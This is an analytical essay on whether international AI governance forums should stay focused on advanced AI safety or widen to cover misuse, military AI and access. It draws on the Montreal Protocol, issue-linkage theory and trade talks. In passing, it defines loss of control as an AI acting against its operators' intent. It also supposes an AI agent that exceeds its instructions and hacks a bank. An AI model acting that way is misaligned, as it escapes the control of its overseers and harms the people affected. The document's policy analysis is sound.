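# The scope of international AI governance bodies: does taking on neighbouring security problems strengthen or dilute them?

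## What a body's scope is, and what today's AI forums cover

International AI governance is the set of meetings, agreements and organisations through which states try to manage artificial intelligence together. The field is young; governments held their first summit on AI safety in 2023, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. Much of the work concerns advanced AI (also called frontier AI), meaning systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Two dangers of such systems that come up repeatedly are loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intent in ways they cannot readily stop, and misuse, where a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm.

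States disagree about how many issues a single body should cover. Some want a body that deals only with the safety of advanced AI. Others want it to cover misuse, military AI and poorer countries' access to the technology as well, and a third group would divide the issues among several linked bodies. Taking on neighbouring problems could strengthen a body by giving more states a reason to join, or it could make the body less effective on the problem it began with.

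### Scope, and what people confuse with it

A body's scope is the set of issues it may take up. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo for governments, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) treat scope as a critical choice in designing any international initiative. They credit a clearly defined scope with part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

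A mandate is the task and authority that member states have given a body. States may leave it implicit or write it into a political agreement, and Velasco and colleagues expect an explicit one to carry more weight. A body can have a very wide scope but little authority. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a scientific panel may assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI anywhere outside the military domain, but its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

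Membership is also distinct from scope, though many objections to a wide scope are really objections to the members it would bring in. Velasco and colleagues warn against adding general topics to the AI summits partly because the few companies that build advanced AI would lose their central place to a far wider circle of technology firms. A host could in principle add the topics without changing who is invited.

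A body's function is what it does with the issues in its scope. It may discuss them, set standards, test AI systems, or verify that states and companies comply. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into eight functions, ranging from safety research to control over inputs such as computing power. It found early efforts at the time to build consensus and set standards, but little implementation support, oversight or certification. Widening a body's scope is harder for some functions than for others. A conference can easily add a session on military AI, but an inspectorate that took on military AI would need access to defence laboratories, which few armed forces would allow. Someone who says that military AI "does not belong" in a body may therefore object only to inspecting it, not to discussing it.

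A body's decision rule matters as much as its scope. Under a consensus rule, any single member can block a decision. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, have taken place under both majority and consensus rules. In autumn 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, approved a resolution that carried a call from 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that in November the 128 parties to the UN's weapons convention, which works by consensus, agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028 and left its legal force open. The comparison is rough, because an Assembly resolution of this sort binds nobody, but the subject was the same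 in both places, so scope alone cannot account for the difference.

### Four ways to widen an AI safety body

A body whose only task is to prevent loss of control of advanced AI could widen its scope in at least four ways, and a government may favour one and reject the rest.

A body could add another cause of harm, which in principle is the smallest of the four steps. It would then also deal with cases such as a criminal group using an advanced AI system to design a toxic chemical. The technology and its developers would be the same, but someone would intend the harm. Ho and colleagues group accidents with misuse and expect the same protocols to help against both: training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or release, and monitoring afterwards.

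Adding another user, nearly always the armed forces, is a different kind of addition. The body's scope would then include an army that uses an advanced model to propose targets and a navy that uses one to plan fuel deliveries, since military AI covers everything from logistics to weapons. Many civilian bodies have a military exclusion, a clause or practice that keeps defence and military uses outside their scope. Autonomous weapons fit only partly in this category because some of them do not rely on AI at all, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. An AI body that took on autonomous weapons would therefore also cover some weapons that do not use AI.

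The body could also take on another technology or hazard. Velasco and colleagues give general cyber security, manipulated content and misinformation as examples. A gang can break into a hospital's computers with stolen passwords and no advanced AI, so a body that takes up such a case has moved beyond its original subject. One test is whether the problem would remain if advanced AI vanished. The boundary is not always clear. If the gang used an advanced model to find the weak point, the case would be misuse of advanced AI and much closer to the original task. Velasco and colleagues fear that expanding into other technologies or hazards would draw the summits into older disputes, such as those over regulating social media.

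Finally, a body's scope might include sharing the benefits of AI, for example by arranging computing time for a university in a low-income country or training its staff to use AI in medical research. Velasco and colleagues consider the opportunities of advanced AI a smaller addition than general cyber security or misinformation, because the technology under discussion stays the same. However, a body that both shared benefits and limited risks would have to spread a technology while restraining it. Ho and colleagues observe that general-purpose AI may be used for harmful purposes as well as useful ones, which could hamper any body that tries to distribute it widely.

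### What "stronger" and "diluted" would look like

Adding issues to a body's scope dilutes the body if it then achieves less on its original issue than it otherwise would have, and strengthens it if it achieves more. Outsiders cannot observe this effect directly, but they can observe four things that bear on it: leaders' attention, commitments on the original issue, who takes part, and whether promises are kept. In *The AI Summit Series*, a post written before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco explains why breadth might hurt several of them.

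Leaders' attention is the scarcest of these goods. The G7, the G20, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and others already invite heads of government and company chiefs every year, and Velasco argues that these leaders will skip a summit that offers them nothing distinct. Those who attend cannot engage deeply with several workstreams at one meeting. The evidence to look for is who attends, their rank, and how much of the programme covers the original issue.

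Commitments on the original issue should be counted separately, because a summit on ten topics can easily produce more pledges than a summit on safety alone and still produce fewer on safety. Commitments that specify who will deliver what, and by when, also deserve more weight than statements of shared concern. At the Seoul summit of 2024, for example, companies committed to present frameworks for managing risk at the next summit in Paris.

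The number of members is a poor measure of participation in a body on advanced AI, which needs the states and companies that build such systems or have legal power over those who do. Velasco and colleagues propose similar entry criteria for a core group, including national AI capabilities and jurisdiction over leading developers. Adding fifty members that meet none of these criteria may make a body more legitimate in the eyes of the world, which has some value, but it does not give the body more direct influence over the laboratories.

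The last measure is whether participants keep their promises. In principle, this is simple to check by comparing what a government or company said it would deliver with what it had delivered by the deadline. But Velasco warns that declarations on many topics pile up from one summit to the next until they become hard to track.

Velasco gives reasons for her expectations but no counts, and she grants that breadth has benefits, such as attention to neglected issues and a better view of how issues connect. The four measures can also move in opposite directions, for instance when attendance rises while safety commitments decline. A fall after a body widens its scope could have another cause, such as a change of government in a leading state, a less experienced host or a rival forum. All four measures record political effort, which may not make any AI system safer.

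### Summits, treaty conferences, expert panels and networks

How easily a body's scope can change depends a good deal on what kind of body it is.

The AI summits have run since 2023 without a formal framework, and each host government has shaped the agenda. For the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, the Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and may choose different priorities. The scope of the series can therefore widen or narrow at every meeting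 without requiring a vote.

The scope of a treaty conference is far harder to change, because the treaty's text fixes what its parties may regulate. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties meet in Geneva, dates from 1980 and covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its parties regulate particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through protocols. A new protocol needs the consent of every party present, but it can legally bind states. Under the decision of November 2026, a group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should become a protocol.

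An expert panel's members are individuals, and it cannot commit any government. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country or employer. The nominees of February 2026 included the journalist Maria Ressa, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. The panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days that produces a summary by its two co-chairs rather than decisions. People from more than 170 countries came to the first Dialogue in July 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies without a vote, perhaps partly because the terms require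 so little of anyone and the preamble excludes the military domain.

Networks of AI safety institutes work at a technical level. An AI safety institute, whatever its current name, is a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such a network can improve how its members measure a danger, but their governments still decide what to do about it.

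The dialogue between the United States and China fits none of these types. The White House announced it in September 2026 and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two sides might set up a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, but did not expect talks on comprehensive governance. The leaders' own talks have since gone further. They agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*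 (2026).

### The main forums as of December 2026

The table adds three forums to those above. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a separate series of summits. The G7 is a group of seven large, rich democracies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, hosts the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative for responsible AI development.

| Forum | Scope | Members | Decision rule |
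|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | The host's choice; for Geneva 2027, prosperity through AI and its safe, responsible use | Governments, companies and civil society groups that the host invites | Each participant decides whether to sign |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Methods for testing advanced AI | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Joint guidance, not binding |
| UN scientific panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI; military exclusion | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Yearly report, not binding |
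| UN Global Dialogue | Safety, capacity gaps, human rights, open-source AI and more; military exclusion | Governments, companies, civil society and other stakeholders | Co-chairs' summary, no decisions |
| REAIM summits | Military AI in general | Governments that the host invites, with experts and companies | Each state decides whether to endorse |
| Weapons convention talks | Autonomous weapons, with or without AI | 128 states | Consensus |
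| US-China dialogue | Mainly dangerous AI incidents | Two governments | Both must agree |
| G7 | AI policy in general, with a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI | Seven states and the EU | Consensus |
| OECD | Principles and policy analysis for all kinds of AI | OECD members, plus partner countries | Consensus |

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping international bodies on one subject with no hierarchy among them. Velasco and colleagues argued in 2025 that the established forums, including the G7, OECD and UN, did not specifically address the most capable systems, and that the summits could fill the gap. This slightly understates the G7's work, since it published its code for developers of advanced AI in 2023. The gap in membership is harder to dispute, since China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD and has no institute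 in the testing network. Velasco and colleagues worried that China might feel excluded and take less part if the summits relied too heavily on that network.

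## The case for a body that deals only with advanced AI safety

Most of the forums in the table deal with AI in general, which people who favour a narrow body see as the problem. Velasco makes the fullest case for one in her post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. She wants the AI summits to deal mainly with advanced AI, include companies and civil society, and align their agenda closely with the work of the AI safety institutes. Velasco and colleagues describe a stricter version, limited to the safety of advanced AI, but recommend a second track on public benefits alongside it.

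### Attention and continuity

Velasco argues that a summit on advanced AI would give leaders, whose attention is scarce, a reason to come. When she wrote, no other major forum focused primarily on advanced AI. The EU's AI Act and the US executive order of the time already treated such systems as a separate category for regulation, which she takes as a sign of demand for a place to discuss them. Every topic the summit shared with the OECD or UNESCO would make it more like a meeting leaders already attend and leave their advisers less time to prepare for the talks on advanced AI.

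The last step in Velasco's argument is that the host changes from summit to summit. A government with a small budget has to continue the work of a richer one, which is easier if the subject stays the same. After Seoul, for example, the French organisers knew that companies were due to deliver their frameworks for managing risk at the next summit. Velasco proposes objectives that cover several years and working groups that continue from one summit to the next.

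In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues say the early summits made swift progress because they were focused, and that this may have saved years compared with building a conventional institution. They also warn that a broader scope "risks diluting" the work on safety. But four of the five authors contributed to the memo by Velasco and colleagues, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

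Some steps of the argument are weaker than others. The point about hosts supports a stable agenda more than a narrow one, because hosts could also build on each other's work if the summits kept the same five topics for a decade, though each host would have more to do. The claim about a gap among the forums is also slightly weaker now that the United States and China have agreed to discuss dangerous AI incidents, although that dialogue does not include companies or other governments.

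The point about attention has a different weakness. A president who cares about jobs or military strength may see little reason to attend a summit on safety alone, even if it is distinct from other meetings. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues expected that keeping the United States in a leading role would probably require making security a core agenda item alongside safety.

### A small group that knows the subject

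Few states and companies have first-hand knowledge of advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues suggest a core group of 15 states and the European Union, plus the leading laboratories. At Seoul, 16 companies signed the safety commitments. Suppose such a group discusses when a developer should hold back a model that has failed a safety test. The developers know how they trained the model, the safety institutes know what the test can detect, and the governments know what their laws allow. If the agenda also includes copyright and the future of work, many members will have little to add on any given item.

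Velasco and colleagues also expect a small, select group to reach concrete outcomes more easily than a universal one, which might have to weaken its texts to suit every member. Velasco adds that a forum centred on states, such as the G7 or G20, could not have produced the Seoul commitments, because companies had to make them.

One objection is that such a body would serve the states that already have advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint about "a small club of rich countries making decisions for the rest of the world". The members might write rules that suit their own companies, while an accident with one of their systems could harm people anywhere.

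Supporters of a narrow body have some replies. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state could host each summit jointly with a country that isn't one, and Velasco wants the summits to feed into the work of the UN. Both ideas would give outsiders more chance to be heard, though not necessarily a share in the decisions. A stronger reply is that rules on advanced AI achieve little without the states that can enforce them. Dennis and colleagues say that a summit without the United States and China could become a "largely empty exercise".

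This reply is a better argument for including the leading states than for excluding others. Experts can determine what a test shows about a model, but how much risk the public should bear is a political question. A government with no AI laboratories in its country has as much standing to answer it as any other.

### How vetoes add up

Another argument for a narrow scope concerns decision rules. Suppose that a body works by consensus and puts all its issues into one package, which members must accept or reject as a whole. If each issue independently has a 10% chance of being vetoed, a package of *n* issues passes with probability 0.9ⁿ. The 10% is purely illustrative, and the table assumes that every package includes safety.

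| Number of issues | Chance that safety passes in a single package | Average number of issues agreed in a single package | Chance that safety passes if members decide each issue separately | Average number of issues agreed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.0 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 90% | 9.0 |

An agreement on safety that would pass nine times in ten on its own would pass only about one time in three as part of a ten-issue package. That is a large loss for anyone who cares mainly about safety. But the package raises the average number of issues agreed from 0.9 to 3.5, so a government that valued all ten equally would prefer it. The argument for a narrow body therefore depends on ranking safety well above the other issues.

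The effect depends even more on the all-or-nothing rule. It disappears if members can decide each issue separately, because the safety item then passes 90% of the time however long the agenda grows. A wide agenda could still leave delegates less time for each issue, but a veto on another issue would no longer block the safety item.

It also matters whether vetoes on different items are independent. If a state has a 10% chance of turning against the body altogether and otherwise accepts everything, a package of any length passes 90% of the time, because a single quarrel causes every veto. Real vetoes probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

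The calculation also uses the same odds for every issue. If members combine safety with one issue that has a 50% chance of being vetoed, the pair passes only 45% of the time, less often than the five-issue package in the table. The choice of issues can therefore matter more than their number. Finally, the odds may change when issues are negotiated together, since a state may accept an item it dislikes in return for one it wants. Political scientists call this issue linkage, and it could make a larger package easier to pass.

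The AI summits have no formal veto, because each government decides whether to sign. But the declaration is a single text, which each government must accept or reject as a whole. The example applies to the summits if the 10% is the chance that an indispensable state, such as the United States or China, refuses to sign because of a given topic. Other governments can go ahead without that state, but the agreement loses much of its value.

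An agenda built to avoid vetoes will leave out the topics that states guard most closely, which may include the gravest uses of AI. States could easily agree on safety rules for civilian systems that put no limit on armies that let similar systems choose targets. Supporters of a narrow body can answer that members would block rules on such uses anyway, and that the REAIM summits and the weapons convention talks already deal with military AI. Velasco and colleagues accept that a focus on advanced AI may create "artificial divisions" within the field, but think that the particular risks of advanced AI justify a dedicated track. Whether it is acceptable to leave military AI to those other forums depends on what they achieve, and the weapons convention's parties have so far agreed only to keep working towards an accord.

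### Was the Montreal Protocol narrow?

Supporters of a clear scope can point to the success of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Velasco and colleagues cite. The International Science Council cites computer models in which the treaty prevents around two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy, groups the treaty with successful agreements on whaling and acid rain, which dealt with "rather narrow issues with specific problems and solutions".

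The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* originally limited two families of chemicals that destroy ozone: chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which were common in fire extinguishers. Amendments from 1990 to 2016 extended it to carbon tetrachloride, methyl bromide and several other groups of chemicals. Most of these additions did not change the problem the treaty addressed, because the new chemicals harmed the ozone layer too.

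Adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol did widen its scope. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases but do not deplete ozone, and Barrett (2008) wrote in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the protocol therefore could not regulate them directly. Eight years later, in Kigali, the parties amended the protocol so that it could.

In a 1990 amendment, the parties also created a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries compensate developing countries for the cost of complying. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. In its early years, the fund gave the treaty a new function without widening its subject, because the money went towards phasing out the chemicals the treaty listed. A narrow AI body could similarly pay for model testers in poorer states without taking on economic development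 in general. But poorer states had more leverage over ozone, because a company could have moved its CFC production to a country outside the treaty. Most states have no advanced AI developer whose cooperation they could withhold.

The history of the Montreal Protocol supports starting with a narrow scope more than it supports keeping one. Extending the protocol to climate does not seem to have harmed its work on ozone, but the extension came late. Barrett judged that the protocol had already accomplished its main work by 1998, 18 years before the Kigali Amendment. The parties later agreed the largest budget yet for the protocol's Multilateral Fund, just under $1 billion for 2024 to 2026, and set aside a significant portion for bringing down global temperatures, according to the IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental talks. In 2025 the fund approved $52.6 million for projects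 on HFCs, nearly as much as the $57.8 million for HCFCs, an older group of chemicals that harms both the ozone layer and the climate. These sums do not show how much the ozone work would have received on its own.

It also offers little support for the veto argument. The parties must seek consensus when they tighten limits on chemicals already on the list. If that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds every party, and a single state could not block it, however many chemicals were on the list. Adding a chemical requires a separate amendment procedure.

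### Other explanations for Montreal's success

A narrow scope is only one possible reason the Montreal Protocol worked. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes its success mostly to American self-interest. The United States expected to gain so much from protecting the ozone layer that acting alone would have been worthwhile. Two US government bodies estimated that depletion would cause more than five million additional deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and switching to other chemicals looked cheap by comparison. The country had banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, so when it began to support international controls in 1983, it was asking others to adopt a policy it already had. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support controls in 1986 as work on safe substitutes advanced.

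Barrett gives more weight to the protocol's design. It bans trade in the controlled chemicals, and in products containing them, between parties and states that stay outside. As of 2008 the parties had never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The cuts were permanent, and developing countries had to meet the same final limits as rich ones after an easier start. An OECD review, written when 163 countries had ratified the protocol, lists its main legal innovations, including its finance, its compliance procedures and its method of tightening controls step by step. The list does not include narrow scope, although the protocol's innovations may not be the same as the causes of its success.

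Barrett gives one good argument for a narrow body, drawn from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Kyoto put several greenhouse gases and all sectors of the economy into one agreement. The same enforcement had to cover all of them, and a penalty that might have worked for one industrial gas could not work for carbon dioxide from every power station and car. Barrett thinks a separate treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol might have controlled the industrial gases better. Similarly, an AI body might be able to check how companies test their models but not how armies use them. If it had to apply one system of enforcement to both, it might settle for the weaker enforcement possible for armies. However, Barrett proposes a set of separate but linked agreements, so his argument does not favour a single narrow body over several.

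Sunstein would instead attribute the contrast with Kyoto to cost. Prominent analyses suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than the country gained, which made American support unlikely whatever the treaty's structure. The two explanations overlap, since Montreal was cheap partly because it covered a few chemicals with substitutes rather than most of the world's energy use. Advanced AI fits this pattern poorly. Its developers have no safe substitute ready for the market, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, notes that AI moves faster than climate change and has more immediate consequences for competition. A narrow scope would not remove those differences.

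Velasco and colleagues see a risk that a summit only on AI's dangers will look alarmist, because people may think it ignores the technology's potential benefits. The ozone talks faced a similar complaint in 1985, when the United States warned that ozone levels might suddenly collapse and European leaders accused it of "scare-mongering". Adding the benefits of CFCs to the agenda would hardly have changed their minds. According to Sunstein, the discovery that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984, followed by detailed scientific assessments, transformed the talks.

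Supporters of a narrow AI body can likewise reply that good evidence is the best answer to a charge of alarmism. Governments commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI at Bletchley partly to provide such evidence. But scientists could measure the ozone hole directly, while much of the concern about advanced AI involves systems that nobody has built yet. A narrow body may therefore face the charge for longer than the ozone negotiators did.

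## The case for a body with a wider remit

Supporters of a body with a wider remit expect it to see more of the danger, strike more bargains and attract more members. These arguments are separate, so a government may accept one and reject the others.

### One model, several kinds of user

A company can license the same AI model to a hospital and a navy, and a criminal may be able to rent or steal it. A body that examines only one kind of use could therefore misjudge how dangerous the model is. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users" (UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). At an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lay with two countries and a limited number of companies (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges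 Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). These are probably much the same companies whose civilian systems a safety body would study.

The victims of an AI incident may not know whether it was caused by misuse or by loss of control. At Bridgetown, the Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a Barbadian bank. The bank would lose the same money whether a criminal had directed the agent or the agent had exceeded its instructions, and investigators might need weeks to find out which. Until then, a body limited to loss of control would not know whether the case fell within its scope.

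A wider body could also learn of faults sooner. Suppose a fault appears on average once in a million tasks, and civilian and military users each run a million tasks a month. If users report every failure, a body that hears only from civilians has a 63% chance of learning about the fault in the first month, compared with 86% for a body that hears from both. The civilian body would reach 86% a month later. The wider remit matters much more if the fault appears only in military conditions, for example when an enemy feeds the system false data, because civilian reports would never reveal it.

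However, a body can learn about a use of AI without governing it. It could collect reports from banks, police forces and even armies, while making rules only for how developers test their models. But few armies are likely to report how their systems fail. A developer may also retrain a model on secret data for an air force, in which case tests of the civilian version will reveal less about the military one. The argument is therefore stronger for adding misuse than for adding military AI, since banks and police forces have fewer secrets to protect.

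### How a second issue can rescue the first

The bargaining argument depends on issue linkage. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes this as a framework in which countries force themselves to negotiate two issues together.

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, noted that most well-known linkages of their time seemed to come from states that were strong on one issue and wanted to use that strength on others. They added a more cooperative motive from the economics of exchange. If two states care most about different issues, each can give way where it cares less, and they can reach more agreements that benefit both.

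*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. The parties may have a zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals they all prefer to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it, or simply help a powerful party extract more from a weak one. Sebenius found similar effects when negotiators add or remove parties, which matters for AI because a wider agenda usually brings in more states.

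Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, argued that governments redefine issues, and link them, as their knowledge and goals change. To see whether this was happening in a negotiation, he asked whether the parties had regrouped old items under larger headings with more ambitious goals, and whether they were starting to accept a common idea behind the new grouping. Some linkages lack such an idea. Haas cites the political scientist Robert Rothstein, who thought that a 1970s plan to manage trade in many commodities linked them only to hold together a diverse coalition of developing countries. Haas calls such linkage tactical, as opposed to substantive.

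In a simple example of the bargaining, state A has leading AI companies and state B has none. Under issue X, both states would report serious AI incidents to each other, which helps A's companies find faults but requires money and staff from B. Under issue Y, A would share computing power with B. Issue Z is a set of limits on military AI. The numbers are invented and measure how much better or worse off each state would be with a deal than without one. A state refuses any deal that leaves it below zero.

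| Deal | Effect on A | Effect on B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | +3 | −1 | B refuses |
| Y alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
| X and Y | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Z alone | −4 | +1 | A refuses |
| X, Y and Z | −2 | +3 | A refuses |

X and Y pass only if members decide them together, since B would reject X on its own and A would reject Y on its own. Deciding each issue separately, which helped the safety agreement in the earlier calculation about vetoes, would therefore block it here.

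Adding Z then prevents a deal, but a third issue need not do so. If A lost only 1 from Z and B gained 2, the three issues together would give A +1 and B +4, and both would accept. Here too, which issues are included matters more than how many, and a government should ask who would lose from each one.

B could try to save the package in the table by compensating A, because the gains and losses still add up to +1. But without Z they add up to +4, so the two states would do better to drop Z and share what remains. This would be easy if both knew the numbers, but A has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and each extra issue gives the negotiators more to find out. As Carraro and Marchiori point out, the early work on linkage stressed these difficulties as well as the benefits. A permanent body could reduce them. *The demand for international regimes*, a classic article on international cooperation,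 argues that states create common rules and institutions partly to get better information and make agreements easier to reach, and that demand for them rises as issues become more interdependent.

### Evidence from farm trade

Farm trade is a hard test for linkage because farm lobbies are powerful and passionate. The political scientist Christina Davis studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), an early version of this work, used 267 cases, each about one commodity. Davis compared talks on farm goods alone with talks that also covered industry, and used a statistical model to estimate how the form of the talks affected the chance that Japan or Europe would open its market. The model also included threats, budget pressure and legal rulings.

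*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004) reports that formally linking farm and industrial goods in trade talks substantially raised the chance of a major market opening in both places, and uses case studies to trace how. In talks about rice alone, a carmaker has no reason to fight the farmers. If the talks also cover cars, and governments must accept or reject the whole package, the carmaker loses its own gains if farmers block the deal on rice, so it will lobby for an agreement on rice.

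Davis distinguishes weak linkage, in which issues share an agenda but negotiators can conclude each at its own pace, from strong linkage, in which they must settle all the issues in a single agreement. The Uruguay Round of world trade talks (1986 to 1994) used strong linkage. Japan ended its ban on rice imports and agreed to import 7% of the rice it consumed, while the EU agreed to cut domestic farm subsidies by 20%. In the Tokyo Round of the 1970s, by contrast, negotiators treated agriculture as a side issue. They made great progress on tariffs for manufactured goods, but Europe refused to modify its farm policy and Japan kept many of its quotas, according to Schoppa's *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's later book.

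The comparison between the two rounds gives weaker support for a wide AI body than it first appears to. Davis found that linkage helped agriculture, the difficult issue that negotiators had added. But dilution concerns the effect on the original issue, and her evidence on that is more worrying. She notes that farm disputes nearly kept one trade round after another from concluding, in which case governments would also have lost their agreements on industrial goods. The Tokyo Round made its progress on manufactured goods without solving the farm problem.

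The effect on AI safety therefore depends on whether safety is the harder issue to agree on. If states resist safety rules but want computing power, negotiating the two together should help safety, much as industrial goods helped to open farm markets. If states would accept safety rules but resist limits on their armies, adding military AI to the negotiations would put the safety rules at risk for the sake of the military ones.

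This evidence has other limits. Negotiators choose when to link issues, and they may do so when they already expect to succeed. In Japan's case, a legal ruling against a policy was the most important single factor, ahead of linkage, though such rulings had no significant effect on the EU. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the carmaker. A company that wants access to foreign markets might lobby its government to accept safety tests, but it could just as well lobby against them.

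Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, describes the wider evidence on linkage as mixed. He cites Paul Poast, who found that linking security and economic issues substantially affected the formation of European alliances. He also cites Michael Tomz, who found little support for the idea that creditors get governments to repay their debts by threatening their trade.

Musgrave's own cases concern linkage by a stronger state. Between 1969 and 1972, President Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the issue to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States still occupied. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to American textile makers, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he refused to link trade with security there. In every case, Washington decided whether to link the issues. In an AI body with a wide remit, a government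 that controls access to advanced models or chips could likewise use that access to win concessions from weaker states on unrelated subjects.

### Who would come for safety alone?

Most states have no company that builds advanced AI, and many of their governments care more about gaining access to the technology than restraining it. Supporters of a wider remit conclude that these states will join only if the agenda includes access, development and capacity (the staff, computers and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI).

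The best example for supporters of a wider remit is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The more than 3,000 participants included delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The agenda covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, international cooperation and human oversight. Guterres opened the meeting by naming safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

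Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries, which would be about two-thirds of the delegations, had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica. He was presumably referring only to separate initiatives such as the AI summits, because every UN member had a seat in the General Assembly when it set up the Dialogue in 2025. Even so, the earlier forums seem to have left out a large part of the world.

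It is less clear that the wide agenda brought these countries to Geneva. The UN invited all its members, unlike the earlier summits, and the Dialogue could not bind anyone, so a universal meeting on safety alone might have drawn similar attendance. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Some of them were no doubt worried about missing the benefits, but when so many leaders raise AI unprompted, a meeting on its safety should not need much added to the agenda to attract them.

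The consultations before the Dialogue are better evidence of what governments want. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the claim that access is what attracts states, but a government that ranks capacity first might still attend a meeting on its second priority.

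### Access as a payment, and access as part of safety

Supporters of inclusion had a chance to make their case at the summits in Paris, Delhi and Bridgetown. In Paris in February 2025, Guterres said that the power of AI lay "in the hands of a few" and asked countries to use it to narrow the gap between rich and poor (Global Issues, *At AI Summit, diplomats and Pharrell mull destiny of tech revolution*, 2025). A year later in Delhi, at the first AI summit in the global South, he said that "a handful of countries" could not decide the future of AI (UN India, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He congratulated India on hosting, which he thought brought the discussion closer to the realities of much of the world. His argument is about fairness, so it holds whether or not including more countries makes a safety agreement more effective.

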